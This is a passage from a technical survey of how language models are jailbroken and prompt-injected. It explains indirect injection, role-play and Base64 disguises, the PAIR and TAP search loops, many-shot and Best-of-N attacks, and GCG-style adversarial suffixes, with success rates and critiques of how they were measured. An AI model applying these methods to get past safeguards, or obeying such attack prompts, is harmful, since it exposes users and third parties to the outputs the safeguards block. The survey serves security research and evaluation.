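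Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable, but their main evidence is the result for the newest model. The four older GPT-3 models printed the string in 13.8% to 30.5% of attempts, and the second smallest of them was almost as vulnerable as the largest.

In these experiments, the attacker was also the person using the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an assistant that reads web pages or e-mail will also read instructions that a stranger has left there. They called this indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for instance, could summarise the page open in the user's browser, and text on that page, even if invisible to the user, could steer the chatbot. An attacker could also plant instructions in public code, send them by e-mail, or hide them in a passage that people copy from a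 website and paste into ChatGPT. A short injection could tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

Greshake and colleagues compared reading such text to running a stranger's program. The attacker could often just state a goal without spelling out each step. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Their evidence is a set of example conversations, which shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they worked.

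### Public jailbreaks and two explanations for them

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began trading jailbreaks on social media, and at least one website collected and ranked them. Many asked the model to play a character without restrictions or to simulate a "developer mode". Others put the request in a story, replaced sensitive words with code words, split the words into fragments for the model to reassemble, or used a cipher. A conversation could also begin innocently and escalate, with each message referring back to the model's last answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, give an attack called Crescendo as an example. (Public red-teaming competitions later gathered such prompts on a much larger scale.)

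Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why these prompts worked.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the third objective conflict with the other two. Suppose a user asks the model from the first section, which refuses to talk about penguins, a question about penguins and tells it to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. Training penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions like the one about the opening, so it writes the agreement. People who have just agreed enthusiastically seldom refuse in the next sentence, so the most likely continuation is a description of a penguin.

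The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read many kinds of text from its general training data, while its refusal training covers far fewer kinds. GPT-4, for example, had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but its refusal training probably included few requests in Base64.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues used 32 requests based on material from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. They gave the models 30 versions of each request, including the unaltered one, and labelled the replies by hand. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. For several attacks, they also built a control without the feature they believed made the attack work.

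| Version of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3% | 0% |
| Answer must open with an agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Control: answer must open with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Control: Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
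| Control: Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% |
| Best combination of several methods | 94% | 84% |

The evidence for the agreeable opening is weak. It worked on seven of the 32 requests to GPT-4, while "Hello!" worked on two, a difference that could be chance. Neither worked on Claude. The evidence for the rules about wording is stronger, with eight successes against none on GPT-4 and five against none on Claude.

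The Base64 results suggest that the two explanations overlap. Encoding only the request did little, although that should have taken it outside the refusal training. Wei and colleagues suggest that encoding the answer helps because a model's decision to refuse depends partly on what it has already written. The agreeable opening also exploits this.

The Base64 attack succeeded on only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, and 91% of the replies were unclear, mostly because the model could not read the text. The vulnerability appeared only in models that could decode the request. The most popular role-play prompt, by contrast, worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request in the same role-play prompt. Yet at least one of the other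 attacks succeeded on Claude for each of the 32 requests. The combined attacks also worked on most of 317 requests that Wei and colleagues had not seen while designing the attacks, with the best succeeding on 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude.

Wei and colleagues expected the problem to persist in larger models, because each new ability would give attackers another way to disguise a request. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a model's safeguards should be as capable as the model itself. For example, a filter needs to be able to decode Base64 to stop a harmful request written in it.

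Results from 2026 only partly support this. Hong and colleagues tested 16 black-box attacks on six commercial models. CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task, succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 68% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. But most fixed disguises had success rates near zero on the newer GPT-5.2. Refusal training can evidently teach at least some models to resist known disguises.

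Disguising a request can also make a small model less likely to give a harmful answer. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the bare requests but to only 24.8% on average after an attack rewrote them. In some cases it couldn't understand the rewritten request. A low attack success rate against a weak model may therefore reflect the model's lack of ability, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64.

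The two explanations remain hypotheses about training data that outsiders cannot inspect, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had confirmed them only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) draws on the idea of mismatched generalisation. It hypothesises that attacks a model resists individually may succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

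### Programs that write the prompts

Handwritten jailbreaks take time and imagination. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gave the job to a second language model. Their method, PAIR, needs only black-box access to the target and works in a loop:

1. The attacking model receives a goal, such as getting the penguin-refusing model to describe a penguin, and writes a prompt. It might ask for the script of a nature documentary.
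2. The target model replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal.
4. If it does not, the attacking model sees its prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of whether it is making progress, and tries again.

The attacking model's context contains all its attempts, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. Chao and colleagues gave the attacker one of three sets of instructions, built on logical argument, appeals to authority or role play. They ran 30 of these loops side by side for at most three rounds each, which limited the attack to 90 queries per request. The results below are for 100 requests to models from 2023 and early 2024.

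| Target | Requests on which PAIR succeeded | Average queries when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

The query averages exclude failures. On GPT-4, 48 successes averaging 23.7 queries and 52 failures at 90 queries each come to about 5,800 queries, or 121 per success. That is still far fewer than GCG's 256,000 per request.

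The judge, a classifier called Llama Guard, adds further uncertainty. In a test on 100 replies, it missed 47% of those that human annotators considered jailbreaks and accepted 7% of those they did not. Missed jailbreaks make PAIR look weaker, because the search continues after it has succeeded, while wrongly accepted replies make it look stronger and become more likely with more attempts. The judge's errors can't be purely random, though, because a 7% chance of error on each reply would almost always produce at least one false success in 90 failed attempts, and PAIR recorded no successes on Claude 2.1.

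In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended PAIR's separate lines of attempts into a branching search called TAP. Like PAIR, it needs only black-box access. Suppose TAP holds three prompts. The attacking model writes four variations on each, and a second model, the evaluator, discards five of the twelve because they have drifted off the subject. The target receives the other seven, and the evaluator scores its replies from 1 to 10. If none earns a 10, TAP keeps the three prompts with the best scores and branches again. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes this as a beam search, a search that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at every step.

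On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier black-box method. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 78% for the earlier method, and used 60% fewer queries. These percentages are not comparable with those in the PAIR table because Mehrotra and colleagues used different requests and judged success with GPT-4 and by hand.

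The researchers also removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. When the attacking model wrote only one variation at a time, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When TAP branched but discarded none of the variations, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the number of queries nearly doubled. Branching therefore accounts for most of the gain in success, while pruning reduces the number of queries.

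*AutoDAN* (2023) uses a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. A language model first rewords a handwritten jailbreak to produce a population of readable prompts. The program scores each prompt by how probable it makes a chosen agreeable opening to the target model's reply, the same kind of loss as in the first section. It keeps the high-scoring prompts and swaps sentences between them. Within sentences, it favours words that appear in high-scoring prompts, and a language model rewords some of the results at random. The program then repeats the process with the new population.

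AutoDAN needs the probability of a particular reply, which usually means having the weights, but it doesn't need gradients. The number of evaluations is the population size times the number of generations, so 100 prompts over 50 generations would need 5,000. When Hong and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from 2025, it succeeded on 78% of requests, compared with 14% for the bare requests. *AutoDAN* reports poor results on Llama 2 when the system prompt was robust. If every prompt in the population makes the agreeable opening almost equally improbable, the scores are too similar to help the program choose between prompts.

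Another approach is to train the attacking model itself. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, trace this idea to 2022. The attacker writes a prompt x, the target returns a reply y, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. That probability is the reward r. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts with high rewards more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to that of an ordinary language model, so the quantity to maximise is

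average r − β · (distance from the ordinary model's distribution)

where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the ideal attacker then writes each prompt with probability proportional to

(its probability under the ordinary model) · exp(average r for that prompt / β)

When β is 0.1, the probability of a prompt with a reward of 0.9 rises by a factor of e⁷, about 1,100, relative to that of a prompt with a reward of 0.2. If the higher-reward prompt was originally ten times rarer, the attacker will still write it about 110 times as often as the other.

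These attackers tend to settle on the first kind of prompt that works. In one example from Yun and colleagues, an attacker kept rewording the same request for a person's home address. To counter this, they periodically retrain the target to refuse the prompts found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them, and restart the attacker from its original weights. To compare the methods, they trained one target on prompts from the older attacker and another on prompts from the new one, then tested each attacker on the other's target. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time and the older one 0.07%.

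A trained attacker needs only the target's replies, unless it also retrains the target, which requires the target's weights. In both cases it must query the target at every training step. The results come from open-weight models with at most seven billion parameters, and the attacker chooses its own subjects, so the success rates are not directly comparable with PAIR's. The classifier that supplied the reward also judged success, which favours prompts that exploit its mistakes.

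### More examples and more attempts

Two attacks from 2024 need little ingenuity and work mainly through quantity.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a single prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, and put the real question at the end. On Claude 2, the attack failed with five exchanges and worked consistently with 256. The attacker needs only one query, but the model must accept very long inputs.

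The loss for the wanted reply fell with the number of examples n approximately as a power law:

loss ≈ C · n^(−α)

Suppose C is 4 and α is 0.3, so that each tenfold increase in n halves the loss. One example gives a loss of 4, or a 2% probability of the reply the attacker wants. Ten examples give 14%, a hundred give 37% and a thousand give 61%. Anil and colleagues found similar curves for harmless tasks, which suggests that the attack relies on the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Further safety training raised the starting loss, so an attacker needed more examples, but it did not make the curve less steep.

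*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called Best-of-N sampling. A program makes random changes to a request, such as capitalising letters or shuffling the letters inside words, and submits each new version separately until one works. The attacker needs to see only the model's replies. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Making random changes worked better than resubmitting the same text.

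If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the formula for repeated attempts in the first section gives a 63% chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts and 99.3% within 5,000. The success rate over a whole benchmark rises more slowly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests have a 1% chance per attempt and the other half 0.01%. The success rate is then 32% after 100 attempts, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. If every request had the average chance of about 0.5%, the success rate would be 99.4% after 1,000 attempts.

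Hughes and colleagues described this slow rise with another power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ a · N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts. The two Claude figures imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. The same curve gives 62% at 1,000 attempts. A developer can therefore use a small test to estimate how often a much more persistent attacker would succeed. This works only if the judge is very accurate. If it wrongly accepts one failed reply in 1,000, independently each time, 10,000 attempts will produce a false success for nearly every request.

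### More capable attackers and more capable targets

How well PAIR and TAP work depends on the model that writes the prompts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They derived a curve that predicts the success rate on a given target from the difference in capability. If the pattern holds, an attacker who works well today will gradually stop finding weaknesses in newer models, though a stronger attacker might still find them.

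In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), the attackers were four models that reason at length before they answer. Each received a goal, then planned and held whole conversations with nine target models without further human help. Overall, the attacks succeeded on 68 of 70 harmful requests (97.14%). That figure covers all 36 pairings of attacker and target, so it is a poor guide to how a particular attacker would do against a particular target.

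An attacking model may refuse to help, so its general capability is not all that matters. Hong and colleagues ran ABJAttack on Qwen3-8B with four models writing the disguises. Vicuna, the oldest and weakest of the four, never refused and had the highest success rate, 61%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 succeeded 44% and 42% of the time, and refused to write 12% and 14% of the disguises, respectively. Excluding those refusals, their success rates were 50% and 49%, still below Vicuna's. Qwen3-8B, attacking itself, had the lowest rate, 27%.

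This is one attack on one small target, so it does not overturn a trend across 600 pairs. It does show that a single number cannot fully describe a model's strength as an attacker. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 both succeeded on only 18 requests, and choosing the best of the four writers for each request would have raised the success rate to 88%.

Against GPT-5.2, the strongest target in the study, adaptive search did much better than fixed disguises. The 16 black-box attacks succeeded on an average of 4.7% of requests, but one of them, GPTFuzzer, succeeded on 41.8%. GPTFuzzer is automated, but it starts from jailbreak templates written by people, which it repeatedly alters. It also had a large effect on its category's average. On the open-weight models, attacks that use a language model to search for prompts appeared to have an advantage of 3.9 percentage points, but when Hong and colleagues left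 GPTFuzzer out, the remaining attacks had a disadvantage of 2.0 points.

### Whether these attacks are social engineering

Chao and colleagues say that PAIR was inspired by social engineering, which means manipulating people into breaking rules, as when a caller poses as a manager to get a password. One could object that such prompts do not belong with adversarial examples, because a persuasive story might fool a person as well as a model, while an adversarial picture fools only the classifier. Wei and colleagues also distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial examples, since jailbreaks aim to bring out abilities that a model has rather than to make it err.

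Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. This supports the idea that the attacks depend on understanding people. But the study used only attacks that imitate human red-teamers, so the correlation may not hold for other kinds of attack.

Other attacks in plain language are hard to describe as persuasion. Nobody would find a request more convincing in Base64 or with random capital letters. A person would also become suspicious after a few attempts, but the target of PAIR or Best-of-N sampling processes each attempt with no record of the earlier ones. These search methods also resemble older attacks on classifiers. TextFooler tried synonyms and kept the ones that lowered the classifier's score for the correct label, and TAP does much the same with whole prompts.

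An altered film review is a valid attack only if its correct label stays the same. For a jailbreak, the equivalent test is whether the developer would still want the model to refuse, and this can settle many cases. A harmful request in Base64 is the same request, so a model that answers it makes the same kind of error as one that mislabels an altered review. If a fictional frame produces only a harmless story, the request has changed and the model has made no mistake. Appeals to authority are harder to classify. Whether a model should answer a question about dangerous drug doses may depend on whether the user really is a nurse, which the model usually can't check.

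## Optimised strings of tokens, from July 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that leaves the request unchanged and appends about 20 tokens of near-gibberish found by automated search. Plain-language jailbreaks, by contrast, usually rewrite the request or wrap it in a story. GCG largely combines existing methods. It estimates the effect of token swaps as HotFlip does, then, like AutoPrompt, shortlists candidates and measures their exact effect. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had reported that similar searches mostly failed on Vicuna.

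### How GCG finds a suffix

Take the model from earlier sections that refuses to talk about penguins. The attacker's prompt is "Describe a penguin" followed by a suffix, which starts out as 20 exclamation marks. The attacker also picks a target, meaning the opening of a reply that complies, such as "Sure, here is a description of a penguin". If the target's tokens are t₁ to t_H, the loss is

L = −Σₕ log p(tₕ | request, suffix, t₁ … tₕ₋₁)

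A suffix that raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.0001 to 0.6, and that of the rest of the target from 0.5 to 0.9, would cut the loss from 9.9 to about 0.6. The model would then open its reply with the target 54% of the time. The loss does not measure the description that follows, so GCG relies on the model to continue as it began, a tendency Wei and colleagues had exploited by asking for an agreeable opening.

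Zou and colleagues considered longer and shorter targets. A complete answer is too specific, because many other answers would do as well and some may be more natural for the model. Using only the word "Sure" is too loose, because a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" likely. Repeating the request in the target keeps the reply on the subject.

At each step, the program runs the model forwards and backwards once. As in HotFlip, it represents each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list of 0s with a single 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to entry j estimates how much swapping in token j would change the loss, and the program ranks possible replacements by this estimate. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one backward pass gives 640,000 estimates. The program keeps the k = 256 most promising tokens at each position, which leaves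 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.

It then draws 512 of those swaps at random, runs the model on each altered suffix and measures the real loss. The suffix with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step. In the published algorithm, this happens even if that suffix has a higher loss than the current one.

AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads its 512 checks over all 20 positions, about 26 to each. Suppose no swap at position 3 can currently bring the loss below 9.7, while several at position 11 would bring it to about 8.4. If AutoPrompt has picked position 3, the best it can do in this step is 9.7. GCG checks only about a tenth of the shortlist at position 11, but it will probably find one of the good swaps.

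Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect. Some of the effect may come from the settings. Both methods had 512 checks per step and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, but AutoPrompt was confined to one position per step, so it had at most 256 different swaps to check.

Over 500 steps, these checks add up to the 256,000 forward passes mentioned earlier. Testing every possible swap in a single step would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 forward passes, so a whole GCG run takes 40% as many passes as one exhaustive step.

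To find a universal suffix, the program adds the losses for several requests, each with its own target. It scales each request's gradient to the same length before adding them, so no single request dominates. It begins with one request and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the requests so far. This gave better results than starting with all of them.

The same sum can run over several models only if they share a tokenizer, because otherwise place j could stand for different tokens in different models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two to four open models at once, and some of these suffixes also worked on commercial assistants.

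### What GCG achieved on open models

Zou and colleagues tested their attack in two ways on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2. In the stricter test, the attacker's tokens made up the whole user message, and the model had to output a particular harmful sentence, averaging 16 tokens, word for word. In the other test, the attacker's tokens were a suffix to a harmful request, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. They also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

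| Method | Exact sentence: Vicuna | Exact sentence: Llama 2 | Own suffix per request: Vicuna | Own suffix per request: Llama 2 | One suffix, new requests: Vicuna | One suffix, new requests: Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% | 98% | 84% |

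The exact-sentence results are the most reliable, because a program can compare two strings and no judge has to decide what counts as harmful. They confirm the conjecture of Carlini and colleagues that a better search over text would succeed where earlier ones had failed. On the easier test, which measured compliance, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG on Vicuna, so that result alone would have given little reason to prefer GCG.

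On Llama 2, a universal suffix, optimised across many requests, worked better than a separate suffix for each request. The universal suffix worked on 88% of the 25 requests used in the search and 84% of new ones, while individual suffixes worked on 56%. One likely reason is that the search for a universal suffix uses more computation. Once the search includes all 25 requests, each step takes 512 × 25 = 12,800 forward passes. A token swap also has to help on many requests at once, which makes it harder for the search to settle on a suffix that suits only one.

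### Cheaper searches

Most of GCG's compute goes to the exact checks. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* lists half a dozen variants designed to make more progress per step, for example by carrying over part of the previous gradient (Momentum-GCG) or changing several tokens at once (MAGIC).

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* introduces T-GCG, which sometimes moves to a slightly worse suffix in the hope of reaching a better one later. The chance of choosing a candidate falls exponentially as its loss rises above the lowest in the batch. On a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, T-GCG raised the success rate measured by phrase matching from 68.7% to 73.6%, but made no clear difference when GPT-4o judged the replies.

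*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a variant that skips the backward pass and instead predicts the gradient from an activation partway through the model. The variant tried 1.5 to 3 times as many candidates in the same time and, in settings where attacks worked at all, produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes. Skipping the backward pass would save little time in a search that runs 512 checks for every gradient, so these speed-ups presumably come from searches with far fewer checks per step.

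Continuous methods avoid the large batch of checks. Like GBDA, they give each position a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and adjust the weights by gradient descent. GBDA did badly in Zou and colleagues' tests. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) argued in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that such methods can work if the attacker keeps the mixtures close to real tokens.

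The weights at each position must be non-negative and add up to 1. A gradient step usually breaks this rule, so the program moves to the nearest set of weights that satisfies it. This is the projection in the method's name. For example, suppose three tokens have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, gradients −0.2, 0 and 0.4, and a step size of 1. The step gives 0.8, 0.3 and −0.3. The projection subtracts 0.05 from each and replaces the negative result with zero, which leaves 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

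These zeros narrow the search. In one run, the number of tokens with nonzero weight at each position fell from about 65,000 to about 10. Another projection limits how evenly the weights can be spread, as measured by 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0.375 for the weights above and 0 for a single token. After each step, the program takes the highest-weighted token at every position, measures the loss of the resulting suffix and saves the best suffix so far.

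With 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. Projected gradient descent ran 28.2 steps per second and GCG ran 0.3, but projected gradient descent processed 25 requests in parallel and the figures average over them. Geisler and colleagues counted successes by phrase matching, which probably counted too many. They also report that GBDA barely gave the target phrase a meaningful probability, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% success rate.

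Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, multiply the weights where Geisler and colleagues subtract from them. Their exponentiated gradient descent uses the update

new weight = old weight · exp(−η · gradient) / (sum of these products at that position)

where η is the step size. With the same three tokens and η = 1, the new weights are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.06. They stay positive and the division makes them add up to 1, so the method needs no subtraction or clipping. However, no weight ever reaches zero. To push the mixture towards a single token, Biswas and colleagues add a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, and increase it as the search goes on. They prove that the basic method converges if the loss is smooth enough, but the proof does not cover the version in their experiments,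 which uses a popular optimiser called Adam.

They tested 200 requests on each of five models with about seven billion parameters. A reply counted as a successful attack only if both a classifier built on Llama 3 and a separate scoring model marked it as harmful.

| Target model | GCG | Projected gradient descent | Exponentiated gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
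| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% |

On Falcon and MPT, exponentiated gradient descent succeeded on five or six more requests out of 200 than GCG, a difference that could be chance. The saving in computation is more convincing, because all the methods ran for the same number of steps and each GCG step includes 512 checks.

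In the comparison by Biswas and colleagues, projected gradient descent beat GCG only on Vicuna, and Geisler and colleagues had tuned the method on a version of that model. But Biswas and colleagues had to write their own implementation because the original was not public, and comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps does not account for the speed advantage that Geisler and colleagues had claimed for projected gradient descent.

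In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) reuse GBDA's Gumbel-softmax technique. Their method, Soft-GCG, starts at a high temperature, where each position is a broad mixture of tokens, and lowers it until nearly all the weight is on one token. On Llama 2, a run took 2.5 minutes, against 81 for GCG, and its suffix had a higher success rate. However, they made only one suffix per configuration in these long runs and measured success by phrase matching. Geisler and colleagues also tried a falling temperature with GBDA but found it much weaker than GCG, so the gain needs confirmation with a stricter judge.

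The same paper changes GCG's loss to depend on how far the model's activations point in the refusal direction, rather than on the wording of the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. After 200 steps, the best version scored 91% by phrase matching, against 76% for ordinary GCG, but no version scored above 9% with either of two safety classifiers.

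### Random search over tokens

An attacker can also optimise the tokens without gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used a random search that changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix. The search keeps the change if the reply becomes more likely to begin with "Sure", and otherwise undoes it.

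The search runs for up to 10,000 rounds and can restart up to 10 times, though one restart was usually enough. Even the maximum of about 100,000 queries is well below GCG's 256,000 forward passes. The attacker needs only the probability of one token, which some commercial services return with their replies.

The search's starting point makes a large difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues first found a suffix for an easy request, then used it to start the search on harder ones. They call this self-transfer and describe it as the key to attacking the Llama models.

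They report success on all 50 test requests for every leading model they tried, including Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply 10 out of 10. Every attack also used a handwritten template that set out rules for the answer, so these results do not measure the random search alone. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template succeeded on all 50 requests without any search. The template also explains how a target of just "Sure" could work despite the objection from Zou and colleagues, since it already dictated what should come after the opening.

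The template alone was not enough for Llama 2 or GPT-4o, so the attack added a suffix found without gradients. So an attack on tokens needs neither gradients nor white-box access. GCG's gradient gives a good shortlist of token changes, but random changes can also make progress if the attacker starts from a good prompt and sees a probability after each attempt.

A provider can withhold these probabilities. The Claude models did not return them, so Andriushchenko and colleagues used other methods, mostly writing the first words of Claude's reply themselves, which Anthropic's interface allowed. Two earlier attacks had used an OpenAI setting called logit bias to work out probabilities, but they stopped working when OpenAI changed how the setting behaved.

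### Models that generate suffixes

Once researchers had thousands of successful suffixes, they could train a model to generate more. AmpleGCG, from 2024, is a language model that takes a harmful request as input and generates suffixes for it. Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller generator in *SALSA*, which doesn't take the request as input.

SALSA is a variational autoencoder trained on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on three small models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. It consists of two networks trained together. The first compresses a suffix into a short list of numbers, and the second reconstructs the suffix from that list. Training also pushes the lists towards a standard bell-curve distribution, so the attacker can then discard the first network, draw random numbers from the bell curve and use the second to turn them into new suffixes.

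SALSA writes 100 suffixes in 0.041 seconds. AmpleGCG-Plus, an improved version of AmpleGCG, takes 3.46 seconds to do the same, and GCG takes 367 seconds to find one suffix. With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on 96% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, while GCG succeeded on 22%.

GCG had only one attempt per request in that comparison, though. With a single suffix, SALSA's success rate was 5%. The table below compares SALSA's results with predictions from the first section's formula for repeated attempts, assuming each suffix has an independent 5% chance of success.

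| Suffixes per request | SALSA's success rate | Predicted from a 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The match is close, so the 96% comes mostly from having 100 attempts with a weak suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues had also achieved a high success rate on a smaller Llama 2 model by repeating requests with no suffix, though their requests were easier and they used a different judge. The timings leave out how long the target model takes to write 100 replies, and the work of finding the successful one among them. SALSA generates suffixes with almost no computation, which helps an attacker or tester only if they can query the target cheaply.

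Rajput and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect generated suffixes to work. If p is the distribution of suffixes in the training data and q the distribution that the generator produces, then

|average success under q − average success under p| ≤ ½ · Σₛ |q(s) − p(s)|

The sum runs over all possible suffixes s. The right-hand side is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no suffix in common. If it were 0.1, and the training suffixes succeeded 20% of the time, the generated ones would have to succeed between 10% and 30% of the time. The inequality is correct, but nearly any success rate for SALSA would satisfy it, because a generator that mostly writes new suffixes has almost no overlap with a list of 1,686 old ones, and the right-hand side is therefore close to 1. The useful evidence for SALSA comes from the experiments.

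The training data also limit the generator. About three quarters of the suffixes came from just one of the three source models, and Rajput and colleagues expect that they will need to collect new suffixes and retrain the generator as developers change their safety training.

### Larger models and stricter judges

Most of these results come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* tests two smaller models and a larger one. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), 39.9% to Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and 4.0% to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (20 billion). Phrase matching gave higher success rates for the two smaller models, 93.3% and 68.7%, but was not useful for GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before it answers and rarely uses the listed refusal phrases.

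The three models come from different companies and had different safety training, so size may not be the cause of the decline. The search also ran for only 200 steps with 100 checks each, or 20,000 forward passes, which is about 8% of the usual budget. A larger model may need a longer search.

Harmful coding requests succeeded more often than AdvBench requests on Llama (63.4%) and GPT-OSS (12.3%). On Qwen the difference was within the variation between runs.

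Cakar and colleagues removed some of these differences by testing four models from one family, Google's Gemma 3. Soft-GCG's success rate, measured by phrase matching, was 100% on the model with 270 million parameters, 57.7% with 1 billion, 33.6% with 4 billion and zero with 12 billion. The 100% means little because the smallest model had become incoherent. Gemma 3's unusually large vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder, but it cannot explain the decline because all four models share it. Each search ran for only 500 steps.

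Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on every request to both the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using an attack that added a template and a good starting suffix. These studies show that a short search without these additions is less successful on larger models, but they don't establish that effective suffixes are rarer for those models.

The choice of judge can affect results more than the choice of model. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) also ran GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which gives four measurements of nominally the same attack on the same target.

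| Experiment | Suffixes | How success was judged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One per request | Reasonable attempt to comply | 56% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | One per request | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Biswas and colleagues | One per request | Two models, both of which must agree | 13.5% |
| Cakar and colleagues | One for all requests, 200 steps | Phrase matching | 76% |
| Cakar and colleagues | The same suffix | Either of two safety classifiers | 0% |

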